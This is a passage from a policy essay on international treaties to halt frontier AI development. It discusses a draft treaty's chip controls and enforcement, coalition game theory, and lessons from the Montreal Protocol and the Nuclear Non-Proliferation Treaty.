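Member states could still own and even make AI chips under supervision. They could use the coalition's computing power for approved purposes, and poorer members would get technical help. The United States and China would bear most of the early cost of monitoring, which should make membership cheaper for small countries that join later.

A state that refused to join would lose its supply of chips, since chip sales to non-parties would face a presumption of denial, while sales to parties would have a presumption of approval. Parties could also refuse to import AI services from non-parties, so that companies there could not profit from neglecting safety. Non-parties would also face sanctions, visa bans and limits on raw materials. The draft does not settle whether they could still rent computing from parties under monitoring, though Scher and colleagues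 say the coalition could ban this too.

These measures are most likely to work on countries that want AI for their economies but don't aim to lead in it. They would have less effect on a government that thought superintelligence would let it escape the sanctions.

#### Duties not to assist

Chip controls do not stop researchers from moving to a non-party, so the draft would forbid parties to fund, host, supervise, teach or publish banned research, or to provide chips for it, wherever it takes place. This would cover projects split across borders, such as a company in one country that employs an engineer in another to operate chips in a third. Researchers who moved to a non-party to continue banned work would risk arrest. The coalition would also pay former AI developers to do safer research, partly so that outsiders would have to offer more to hire them.

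Parties would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum, and auditors would work inside some high-risk organisations. The ban on publishing could slow the spread of new methods, but outsiders could still use anything published before it took effect.

#### Force and withdrawal

If a non-party began a forbidden project, the draft would let parties go beyond sanctions and sabotage its computers, seize its chips or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter. This reading is contentious because the article refers to cases in which "an armed attack occurs".

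A state that left would face the same threat. Before leaving, it would have to hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and large clusters, and afterwards it would have no recognised right to AI infrastructure. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

Such rules are more credible against a middle power than against either founder, because nobody could easily confiscate the data centres of a nuclear-armed superpower that had changed its mind. The design also depends on China joining, because if it stayed out, the last resort would be to attack it.

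In their reply, Scher and colleagues relax the universality requirement only for consent. They write that a halt must extend to all countries, but they would proceed without the consent of some and enforce the halt on them anyway.

#### Who would decide

The coalition would not be limited to democracies. An executive council would govern it by consensus, with the United States and China as its initial members, so China, an autocracy, would have a veto. The council could add members and invite other states to its discussions, but only its members could amend the treaty. Democracies such as France, Japan and South Korea would have duties but no vote.

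That veto would give China considerable power over the affairs of democracies. Any transfer of chip-making equipment would need the council's agreement, so Beijing could stop ASML from selling a machine to a South Korean factory. An inspector from China would also have to give written approval for each training run in the monitored range, including those in American laboratories.

The council would also have to agree unanimously before inspectors could visit a suspected secret site, so the agreement as drafted would let either founder block an inspection of itself. The other founder would still have its spies and satellites, and continuous monitoring of declared facilities, but anyone who distrusts Beijing would see this veto as a serious gap. Denying a vote to the state under suspicion would easily fix it, if both founders would accept that.

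### What could break the chip strategy

Chinese self-sufficiency in AI chips would do the most damage to a coalition that left China out. Evidence from 2026 suggests that self-sufficiency is some way off. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three or four years until at least 2030. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory in 2028 as China made for it, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. But demand for Huawei's chips in China is strong. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports a forecast that the company's revenue from AI chips will rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in 2026. Huawei also plans to stack layers of circuits from 2030, which might reduce its need for the lithography machines it cannot buy.

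Epoch AI estimates that chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 is about a third of all the AI computing power in the country. Some of the evidence comes from mismatched customs records. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz treats this gap as a sign of smuggling, though it is not proof. Malaysia has no frontier laboratory, but a coalition that relied on restricting access to chips would want Malaysian customs officers to cooperate from early on.

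The draft treaty would track chips from the factory, unlike present controls, and few smugglers would have customers as rich as China's technology companies. But an outsider could reach the treaty's training limit in under two days with 6,600 chips, a hundredth of the middle estimate of the number smuggled into China.

Better algorithms are a greater threat over a longer period, because they increase the number of states that matter. If the computing needed for a given capability continues to fall to a third each year, training that takes 16 H100s today will take less than one in three years. A treaty that needed only a handful of states at the start would gradually come to need almost all of them. In a recent example from Stanford HAI, a small open model called OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model),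 thanks to more careful selection of training data. However, those benchmarks do not cover all of Grok 4's abilities, and a model with 90 times fewer parameters does not necessarily need 90 times fewer chips.

The MIRI team expects that a state outside the coalition with little computing power would need many years to catch up through research alone. That expectation seems less reassuring now that AI systems have begun to do much of the research, because a state that can run capable open-weight models can use them to work on better algorithms without training anything large.

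The suppliers could also change their minds. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire notes in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that this was the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever allowed China to buy. Tom's Hardware later reported that the shipments had stalled amid regulatory uncertainty. Even so, the plan showed that denial lasts only as long as the governments that control the chokepoints support it.

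### Why voluntary coalitions stay small

Once we know which states an agreement needs, we still have to explain why they would join. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), Scott Barrett asked how many countries would sign a treaty that no higher authority could enforce. His answer was discouraging, and a simple version of his model with ten identical states shows why.

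Suppose that when a state holds back, it loses 4 and each of the ten states, including itself, gains 1. No state would hold back alone, because it would lose 4 to gain 1. If *k* states hold back together, each of them gets *k* − 4 and every other state gets *k*.

| States that hold back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 18 |
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 24 |
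| 5 | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 36 |
| 10 | 6 | – | 60 |

The treaty is stable with five members. A sixth state gets 5 if it stays outside and 2 if it joins, so it stays outside. None of the five wants to leave, because the remaining four would gain nothing on balance by continuing. Assuming they then gave up, the state that left would get 0 instead of 1. The treaty survives with half the states and half the possible benefit, and the outsiders do better than the members.

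As the number of states grows, the treaty achieves a smaller share of what full cooperation would. With a hundred states and the same costs and benefits, the stable size is still five, and the share is only 5 per cent. Raising the cost of restraint to 8 makes a coalition of nine stable in the ten-state world, but full cooperation is then worth only 20 in total instead of 60. Barrett found more generally that treaties of this kind attract many members mainly when there is little to gain from cooperating.

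A minimum participation clause delays a treaty until a stated number or share of states has joined. If the treaty needs all ten, each state can choose between a payoff of 6 with the treaty and 0 without it, so each has a reason to join if it believes the others would abandon the treaty should it refuse. That threat is hard to believe, because if one state refused, the other nine would still get 5 each by going ahead, and the state that refused would get 9.

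Changing the payoffs is more promising. In this example, joining a coalition of five or more always leaves a state 3 worse off. A members-only benefit worth more than 3, such as access to chips, would therefore bring in the sixth state and all the rest. Trade measures can stop free-riding in the same way, by penalizing outsiders. Chip access is an unusually good inducement because the coalition already controls it, but it has to come with monitoring so that members don't use the chips for the AI development the agreement restricts.

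Barrett's model assumes identical states, but the states that matter for AI differ. Suppose only two can train frontier models, and restraint gives each of them 10, but only if both hold back. With the same cost of 4, each gets 6 from a treaty. If either left, both would lose the benefit, so neither could free-ride on the other's restraint. A state might still leave if it valued winning the race at more than 6. For the United States and China, then, racing is a greater temptation than free-riding, and an agreement between them depends heavily on inspection. Free-riding is more of a problem among the dozens of states whose help is useful but not essential.

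### Small and deep, or broad and shallow

Even when many states are willing to join, admitting them all at once may weaken the rules. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that an organisation should begin with the states that most want to cooperate and admit others as their preferences move closer to those of the members. Newcomers then accept the existing rules, whereas reluctant states that join at the start help to write the rules and make them less demanding.

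If five states would accept cuts in their AI training of at most 10, 8, 6, 3 and 1 units, a treaty that requires the same cut from all of them can set that cut no higher than 1 unit, for a total of 5. The three most willing states could agree to cut 6 units each, for a total of 18.

In *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (2004), Michael Gilligan replied that the trade-off comes from assuming that every member has the same obligation. If the treaty lets each of the five states promise as much as it will accept, the total is 28 and no state has to stay out, so adding members does not make the treaty shallower.

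Gilligan's point applies well to AI for most countries. A state with no large data centres could promise not to host forbidden training runs and to check its ports for smuggled chips, without accepting the inspections that American laboratories would need. Admitting it on those terms need not loosen the limits on other members, as long as membership does not come with a veto.

Unequal obligations are much harder to sustain between rivals, because a looser limit gives one side a head start. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five allowed to the United States or Britain. Japan accepted the ratio, came to resent it, and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. The totals in the example are also a poor measure of safety because, as with carbon leakage, activity outside the agreement matters too. If China is the state that will accept a cut of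 only 1, the three enthusiasts can cut deeply and still leave the most dangerous outside project untouched.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) warn that clubs of like-minded countries, though they reach decisions easily, may find it harder to enlist other countries later. They do not test this judgement. They also think that urgent risks might at first need a smaller group, of either frontier AI states or "aligned states with relevant expertise".

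Those two groups would face different recruitment problems. A group of frontier states would include China, and most of the countries left to recruit would have little computing power and much to gain from access to more. A group of aligned states would probably put off recruiting China, so any difficulty would be in recruiting the outsider it most needed.

States outside a club sometimes adopt its standards or later join. Ho and colleagues note that many states that are not full members of the Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, follow its standards because they see them as in their own interests. The G7 founded the task force in 1989, and China joined eighteen years later, in 2007. A democratic club for AI would have to win China over much faster, since the American lead is roughly eight months.

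## How did the Montreal Protocol reach every state?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the part of the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. Like carbon dioxide, these gases do the same damage wherever they escape, so rising use in a few large countries outside the treaty could have cancelled out its members' cuts.

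Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. A year later it had 46 signatories, including the United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and the main western European producers of ozone-depleting substances, but not China or India. Membership became universal on 16 September 2009, when Timor-Leste joined as the 196th party (UN Environment Programme, *Timor-Leste Makes Montreal Protocol First Global Environmental Agreement to Achieve Universal Ratification*, 2009).

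### A start that depended on the big consumers

A government that signs a treaty shows that it intends to join, but it becomes a party only when it ratifies. Under Article 16 of the original text, reproduced in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the protocol would take effect on 1 January 1989 if at least eleven parties had ratified it and they accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's estimated consumption in 1986. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports.

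Eleven small countries could not have brought the protocol into force, because the ratifying states also had to account for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. A government could therefore ratify early without worrying that its own chemical companies would face limits while most of their large competitors did not. Twenty-nine states and the European Community ratified before the protocol took effect on 1 January 1989, according to the dates in UNEP's *Status of ratification, accession, acceptance or approval of the agreements* (2009). They included the Soviet Union and Nigeria, which was then under military rule.

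### Trade bans, and a way out of them

Article 4 contains the protocol's non-party trade measures, which are bans or limits on trade with states outside the agreement. In the 1987 version they arrived in stages:

- **Imports of the chemicals.** Within a year of the protocol taking effect, parties had to stop buying CFCs and halons (related chemicals used in fire extinguishers) from non-parties.
- **Exports of the chemicals.** From 1993, developing parties could not sell them to non-parties. Other parties could, but had to count those sales as part of their own consumption. A later amendment replaced this with a ban for everyone.
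- **Products containing them.** Parties would draw up a list of goods, such as refrigerators, and then stop importing them from non-parties.
- **Products made with them.** Factories used CFCs to clean circuit boards, which left nothing in the finished product. Parties had five years to decide whether they could ban such goods, and in 1993 they concluded that they could not.

Parties also had to discourage exports to non-party states of the technology for making the chemicals, and could not give new subsidies or credit for building plants there.

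Under the trade bans, a country that stayed out would lose customers if it made CFCs or refrigerators, and suppliers if it made neither. These losses would grow as more states joined, because fewer trading partners would remain outside.

Under an exemption in paragraph 8, parties could go on buying from a non-party if their annual meeting found that the non-party was keeping to the limits, had banned trade with other outsiders, and had submitted data to prove both. Victor (1996), in *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure*, reports that a committee of ten parties examined these data and judged which non-parties deserved the exemption. The penalty therefore depended on a state's conduct, and a government with political reasons for not joining could still avoid it. Some proposals to certify national AI rules work in a similar way.

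The exemption may also have made the bans easier to defend under trade law. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (De Anzizu, 2023) argues that World Trade Organization (WTO) rules allow treaties to restrict trade with outsiders, but that the restrictions should match those the parties apply to each other.

### What China and India obtained

Rich countries had used most of the CFCs, and poorer ones wanted cheap refrigeration too. Article 5 let a developing country delay each cut by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person a year and stayed below that level during the delay. For a country of a billion people, the limit was 300,000 tonnes a year.

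The delay did not persuade China and India, the two countries whose absence would have mattered most. *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre 2000) cites an estimate from the time that they would consume a third of the world's CFCs by 2008. The 1987 text mentioned financial help but did not specify the amount or who would pay.

In June 1990 the parties met in London and created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer parties pay developing ones to give up the chemicals. They set it at $160 million for the first three years, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined. China joined on 14 June 1991 and India on 19 June 1992, and each accepted the London Amendment on the day it joined.

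In return for joining, China and India got money, technical help and several more years of growth. They also got some protection in case the money didn't arrive. The amended Article 5 of *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) links developing countries' ability to comply to the help they receive. If a developing country could not meet its targets for lack of help, it could notify the other parties, and they could not use the non-compliance procedure against it until they had met to discuss the problem.

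The bargain cost money and also allowed developing countries to make more ozone-depleting chemicals. Their first limit on CFCs, a freeze at the 1995 to 1997 average, took effect in July 1999, eight years after China joined. Until then a country had a reason to increase production, because this could raise its later limit and it could expect the Fund to pay for closing the new factories. DeSombre reports that in 1996 China asked for money to convert one halon plant while it was building others. The Fund's executive committee tightened its rules to stop this, but by 1999 China made 90 per cent of the world's halons.

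### Votes for two groups of countries

The protocol lets parties tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers without writing a new treaty. If they cannot agree by consensus, they can vote, and after six months the result binds every party, including those that voted against it. The original target for developed countries was a 50 per cent cut in the main CFCs by 1999. Parties used this procedure to change it to a complete phase-out by 1996.

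The distribution of votes therefore mattered a great deal. In 1987 a decision required two-thirds of the parties voting, and those in favour had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption, which gave the large consumers most of the power. The London Amendment replaced the consumption test, so a decision now needs two-thirds of all votes, a majority of developing parties and a majority of the rest. The Fund's committee has equal numbers from each group and a similar voting rule.

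The double majority reassured developing countries in 1990, but in practice it now protects developed ones. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2023) counts 147 developing parties and 51 others. If all 198 vote, a decision needs 132 votes. Even if all 51 vote in favour, 81 votes must come from developing countries, which is already a majority of the 147. The requirement for a developing-country majority is therefore redundant at full turnout. The requirement for a developed-country majority, however, lets 26 developed countries block a decision that every other party supports, so the protocol gives a minority a veto while still including every state.

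None of these rules depended on how a state was governed. The parties classified states by wealth and consumption per person, and based trade bans on membership and conduct. China joined two years after its army killed protesters in Beijing, and North Korea joined in 1995.

### How trade penalties tip the balance

The ten-state example of Barrett's coalition model helps explain why the trade bans and the threshold for starting worked well together. In that example, a state that held back lost 4 while every state gained 1, and voluntary membership stopped at five. Suppose that each outsider also loses 0.5 in trade for every member, and that members lose nothing by imposing this penalty.

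| States already in | The next state gets if it stays out | It gets if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 8 | 4 | 5 |
| 9 | 4.5 | 6 |

The trade penalty attracts new members only once the coalition is large enough. With five members, the penalty is too small to attract a sixth, and with six, a seventh state would be indifferent. Once seven are in, the eighth gains by joining, and the ninth and tenth gain even more.

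A minimum participation clause can get the coalition past that point. Suppose the treaty takes effect only when eight states have ratified. A state risks nothing by ratifying early, because it has no duties until then. In the example without trade penalties, a state could still refuse to join, hoping the rest would go ahead without it. With the penalties, refusing leaves it worse off whatever the other seven do, because it gets 3.5 if they go ahead and nothing if they give up, while joining would have given it 4.

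More generally, if restraint costs a state *c* and the trade penalty is *p* per member, a state gains by joining a coalition of *k* members when

*pk* > *c* − 1

When restraint costs a state *c* = 4 and the trade penalty is *p* = 0.5, joining is worthwhile only if the coalition has more than six members (*k* > 6). If the penalty were only 0.2, the coalition would need more than 15 members, and if restraint cost 8 instead of 4, it would need more than 14. Neither is possible with ten states. Payments from members reduce a newcomer's cost. If they cover half of the original cost of 4, joining is worthwhile once there are more than two members, and if they cover all of it, the newcomer gains even without a trade penalty.

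William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale University, simulated a more realistic version in *Climate Clubs* (2015). He divided the world into 15 regions. Club members agreed on a minimum price for carbon dioxide emissions and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. Without tariffs, the only stable coalitions made minimal emissions cuts. At moderate carbon prices, small tariffs held together large coalitions that made substantial cuts. At $100 a tonne, the highest price he tested, even a 10 per cent tariff could not keep every region in.

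The Montreal Protocol's trade bans covered far fewer goods than Nordhaus's tariffs would, but giving up CFCs also cost far less than giving up fossil fuels would. In both cases, the penalty has to be large compared with the cost of restraint. Trade penalties may therefore fail to deter a government that believes frontier AI training will bring it decisive military or economic power, since holding back could be a greater loss than any plausible loss of trade.

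### Did trade or money bring states in?

De Anzizu credits the trade bans with universal ratification, while DeSombre gives more of the credit to the Fund. The dates on UNEP's list offer some support to both views.

| Period | New parties | Total at the end | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| To end of 1988 | 30 | 30 | Threshold for starting reached |
| 1989 | 22 | 52 | Import ban due by 1 January 1990 |
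| 1990 | 13 | 65 | London meeting creates the Fund |
| 1991 | 8 | 73 | China joins |
| 1992 | 23 | 96 | India joins; export ban due on 1 January 1993 |
| 1993 | 34 | 130 | Export ban in force |
| 1994–1999 | 41 | 171 | Developing countries' first limit on CFCs |
| 2000–2009 | 25 | 196 | Timor-Leste completes the membership |

(The list covers parties that existed in 2009, so the early totals leave out a few states that have since disappeared, such as East Germany.)

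The busiest period was 1992 and 1993, when 57 parties joined, but the dates alone do not show why. The trade explanation fits, because most countries made no CFCs and the export ban threatened to cut off their supplies. The Fund had also just begun to pay for projects, and five of the 57 were new states that had succeeded to the membership of Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia.

The case that the Fund brought states in is stronger for China and India. They made their own CFCs and had large home markets, so they could do without the parties' chemicals. DeSombre adds that they might have supplied other outsiders and created a rival trading bloc, in which case the trade bans would have given some states a reason to stay out. China and India stayed out while the trade measures were the only inducement and joined after the parties promised money.

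DeSombre puts Brazil in the same group and says it joined in 1992. On UNEP's list, Brazil joined in March 1990, three months before the London meeting, and accepted the London Amendment in 1992. More than twenty other developing countries joined before the Fund existed. Some may have expected the Fund, since negotiations were already under way, but clearly not every country needed the promise of money to join.

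The negotiators later disagreed about what the trade measures were for. Some said the main aim had been to win members, while others remembered winning members as a side effect of rules meant to stop chemical companies from moving to countries outside the treaty. The measures could serve both purposes, but if the drafters were mostly thinking about companies moving, a government's decision to join in 1993 is weaker evidence that the measures served to win members.

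The best statistical evidence concerns the protocol's later amendments, each of which a state must ratify separately. Lundberg and colleagues found that countries ratified them faster after signing regional trade agreements, especially ones with clauses on ozone-depleting chemicals. Trade ties seem to speed up ratification, but these states had already joined the protocol or were about to.

Taiwan's disputed status kept it out of the protocol, but it responded to these pressures by following the phase-out schedule.

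### Why the chemicals were unusually easy to give up

DeSombre calls the ozone treaty "remarkably particular" and warns against expecting other treaties to repeat its success. The treaty covered a short list of man-made chemicals with specific uses. The countries most worried about the ozone layer had also done most of the damage, so they could begin by regulating their own companies. Rooper (2024), in *An International Climate Success Story*, takes the protocol as evidence that an agreement can start small if the first members include the major producers. It also helped that a few large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs.

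DeSombre shows that the prospect of regulation came before most cheap substitutes for CFCs, although a common explanation for the protocol's reach is that they were already available. DuPont, the leading American producer, stopped looking for most substitutes at the beginning of the 1980s and resumed only in 1986, when regulation looked likely. By 1988 companies were announcing competitive alternatives for electronics and food packaging, but many other substitutes sold for five to ten times the price of CFCs. An American tax then made the old chemicals more expensive, roughly tripling the price of many of them by the mid-1990s.

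American producers also stood to gain from the treaty, because they expected strict rules at home and wanted their foreign competitors to face the same ones. Once governments had promised to phase out CFCs everywhere, the company with the best replacement could sell it worldwide. The treaty thus helped create the substitutes that made it affordable, but this still depended on chemists finding them.

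### Cheating inside a universal treaty

Universal membership ended leakage to non-parties, but some leakage reappeared among the parties. Developing countries could legally make CFCs for years after rich countries had stopped, so companies from rich countries set up joint ventures there to continue production, and smugglers brought the chemicals back. DeSombre cites a 1995 industry estimate that up to a fifth of the CFCs in use might have come from the black market, and says that in some American ports only narcotics were more valuable as contraband. Much of the supply seems to have come from Russia, which had been a party since 1988.

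The most serious known violation came later and involved CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. Every party was supposed to have stopped producing it by 2010, apart from small exemptions, but in 2018 scientists reported that worldwide emissions were rising again. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. They estimated that the region emitted about 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which accounted for at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise.

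China inspected foam factories and closed illegal plants. The parties discussed the problem at their annual meetings, and in November 2019 they adopted a decision encouraging governments to find and stop illegal production and report its causes, according to the WTO's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer and Montreal Protocol*. Global CFC-11 emissions fell by about a quarter between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their pre-2013 level.

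Nobody can be sure how much the treaty contributed to that result, since publicity alone might have embarrassed China into acting. But China had accepted the rule it was accused of letting its companies break, and other governments could ask about it at regular meetings. If China had not joined, they could still have complained about the environmental harm, but they would have had no legal grounds.

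The protocol's own enforcement is gentle. Any party can report itself or another party to the implementation committee, and the secretariat can also raise a case. Victor found that in its first years the committee could do little more than discuss problems, publicise them and make recommendations. It asked 16 governments why they had not reported their data. Four did not cooperate, while half of those it questioned produced some figures. The committee had more influence when funding was at stake. It threatened only once to cut off a country's support from the Multilateral Fund, and that country, Mauritania, responded almost immediately. In 1995 Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Poland and Bulgaria told the committee that they were about to miss their targets. International funding for the first three then depended on the committee's approval of their plans to comply.

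### Which of these conditions exist for AI?

The AI industry is concentrated, as the CFC industry was, so an agreement could start with a few states. The Montreal Protocol took effect only once states with a set share of CFC consumption had joined. A similar threshold for computing power would require the United States and China to join before the agreement bound anyone. Most countries also want advanced chips and cannot make them. Denying them chips would work much as the ban on CFC exports did, but Huawei could eventually become an alternative supplier, as DeSombre feared China and India would for CFCs.

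Trade bans would be a weaker threat against China itself, because American export controls already deny it most of what a treaty could take away. The parties could offer to relax those controls, which would be closer to the Multilateral Fund's grants than to Article 4's trade restrictions. The offer would need much stricter supervision than the Fund, because China might gain a strategic advantage from it, which was not a concern with grants for refrigerator factories.

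Frontier training has no obvious substitute either. DuPont could support a ban on CFCs because it expected to sell their replacements. An AI company that agreed to stop at today's level could still sell its existing models, and perhaps safer specialised ones, but it would give up the product its investors are paying for. Rules against AI services from non-parties would also face the problem of the circuit boards, because a customs officer cannot tell whether a piece of software or a drug was made using a forbidden model.

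Illegal CFC production is also easier to detect from abroad than a forbidden training run would be. Monitoring stations in other countries detected illegal CFCs in air from eastern China. A data centre uses a great deal of electricity and is hard to hide from satellites, but from outside, a forbidden training run looks much like permitted work on the same chips.

Time is probably the largest difference. CFCs cause damage slowly and cumulatively, so the parties could let China expand production for eight years and still protect the ozone layer. An AI treaty that gave China a similar delay would achieve very little, because China is already close to the American frontier. The protocol's method of starting with some states and paying the others to join later could still work for countries that are far from frontier training, but China would have to accept limits from the start.

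## What does nuclear and chemical nonproliferation show about the states left outside?

The Montreal Protocol eventually bound every state. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has nearly done the same, with 191 parties. But of the nine countries that have nuclear weapons, three never joined and North Korea says it has left. Those four did a good deal of damage from outside the treaty, and several members built secret weapons programmes while inspectors were visiting them.

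### A treaty with two classes of member

The NPT opened for signature in July 1968 and took effect on 5 March 1970, once the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and forty other states had ratified it. Its text, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China had done so by then.

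The two classes have different duties:

- **Everyone else** promises never to make or acquire nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that nobody diverts material from peaceful uses.
- **The five** promise not to give anyone nuclear weapons or help other states make them, and to negotiate "in good faith" on disarmament. The treaty does not require them to admit inspectors.
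- **All parties** keep the right to nuclear energy, and those that can must help others to develop it. They may supply nuclear material to a state without the bomb only if inspectors can follow it.

Each of the five nuclear-weapon states can also veto an amendment, because it needs a majority of all the parties that includes all five. Two of the five were communist states in 1968.

### The path to 191 parties

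According to the dates in the briefing book, 45 of today's parties had joined by the day the treaty took effect. That number rose to 107 by the end of 1979, 137 by the end of 1989 and 186 by the end of 1999. The end of the Cold War explains much of the growth in the 1990s, since 20 of the 49 states that joined in that decade had emerged from the Soviet Union, Yugoslavia or Czechoslovakia.

Several of the states that joined late were especially important. South Africa acceded in July 1991, after secretly building six bombs and taking them apart. China followed on 9 March 1992 and France on 3 August, according to a British government answer in Hansard's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1992). Ukraine joined in 1994, Argentina in 1995, Brazil in 1998 and Cuba in 2002. In May 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely.

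The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would have let China and France keep their weapons, but both waited until 1992 to join, 22 years after it took effect. In the meantime, France sold Iraq a research reactor, and American officials believe China gave Pakistan a bomb design in the early 1980s.

### Who is outside in 2026

| State | Position | Weapons |
|---|---|---|
| India | Never signed | Tested in 1974 and 1998 |
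| Pakistan | Never signed | Tested in 1998 |
| Israel | Never signed | Has never confirmed an arsenal, but almost every expert believes it has one |
| North Korea | Joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Six tests between 2006 and 2017 |
| South Sudan | Has not joined since its independence in 2011 | None |

North Korea's status under the NPT is legally unclear. Article X lets a party leave if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, on three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council. North Korea gave notice in March 1993 and suspended it in June, a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving at once, arguing that it had already served all but one day of the notice. As Finke notes, the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, and the usual total of 191 parties still includes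 North Korea.

Iran is still a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but may leave soon. The IAEA's board found it in breach of its inspection agreement on 12 June 2025, the day before Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites. The United States joined the bombing, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency. It has since let inspectors into some undamaged sites but not the bombed ones. On 9 September 2026 the board voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). Russia and China voted against and can veto any action by the Council.

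In the same month, Iranian legislators submitted a bill to leave the treaty, according to the state broadcaster Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). The bill had not passed by 23 November, when the Russian news report *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о нераспространении* (Церковный, 2026) quoted an Iranian member of parliament as saying that deputies had the will to adopt it.

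The dispute also helped prevent agreement at this year's Review Conference, which the parties hold roughly every five years to take stock of the treaty. The conference ended on 22 May, the third in a row without an agreed document. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, report that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran can never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its inspected facilities. Negotiators had already dropped a paragraph on North Korea's weapons, apparently because Russia objected. The next Review Conference will be in 2031.

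The treaty still binds its parties when these meetings end in deadlock, but deadlock makes its rules hard to update. Different kinds of government have blocked agreement, with the United States doing so in 2015 and Russia in 2022.

### Did democracies behave better?

The NPT is "open to all States", and autocracies joined early. Syria ratified in 1968, Iraq, Poland and Hungary in 1969, and the Soviet Union and Iran in 1970. Many democracies took longer. West Germany, Italy and the Netherlands ratified in 1975, Japan in 1976 and Switzerland in 1977.

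India and Israel, which never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, are usually classed as democracies. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden has called India an "electoral autocracy" since 2021, but few people would have done so when it tested nuclear devices in 1974 and 1998. Fear of particular neighbours explains the holdouts better than their form of government does. China defeated India in a war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Pakistan feared India, and Israel feared the Arab states around it.

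So regime type did not predict which states joined or went without the bomb, but it did predict which ones cheated after joining. The IAEA's board has formally found Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria in breach of their inspection agreements, and all six were autocracies when they committed the breaches. Romania's new government itself reported the secret plutonium experiment carried out under the old one. Scientists in South Korea, a democracy, secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium in 2000, and the board expressed concern but did not formally find a breach. Still, this record supports the claim that autocracies are less likely to keep their promises.

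A democracies-only NPT would not necessarily have worked better. It would have lost the Soviet Union, which pressed its own allies to comply, and would not have gained India or Israel, which didn't want to join. It would also have had no inspectors in North Korea. In 1992 the IAEA took samples there that did not match the plutonium the government had declared, so the world learned of the problem eleven years before North Korea withdrew from the treaty.

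### What a few outsiders did

India exploded its first nuclear device in May 1974 and called the test peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor supplied by Canada, with heavy water from the United States. India had received both on the understanding that it would use them only for peaceful purposes. India had not signed the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty. It alarmed the countries that exported nuclear technology and gave Pakistan another reason to speed up its own nuclear weapons program.

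Pakistan relied on Abdul Qadeer Khan to develop its bomb. Khan was a metallurgist who worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a supplier to Urenco, a European uranium enrichment company. He took home designs for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, and knew which firms made the parts. Pakistan then built its own enrichment plant. From the late 1980s, Khan sold the technology to Iran, and later to North Korea and Libya. Libya also received drawings for a warhead.

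Khan's network had workshops and middlemen in Switzerland, Germany, South Africa, Turkey, Malaysia and Dubai. In October 2003 Western governments diverted a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Khan confessed on television the following February, and Pakistan's president pardoned him.

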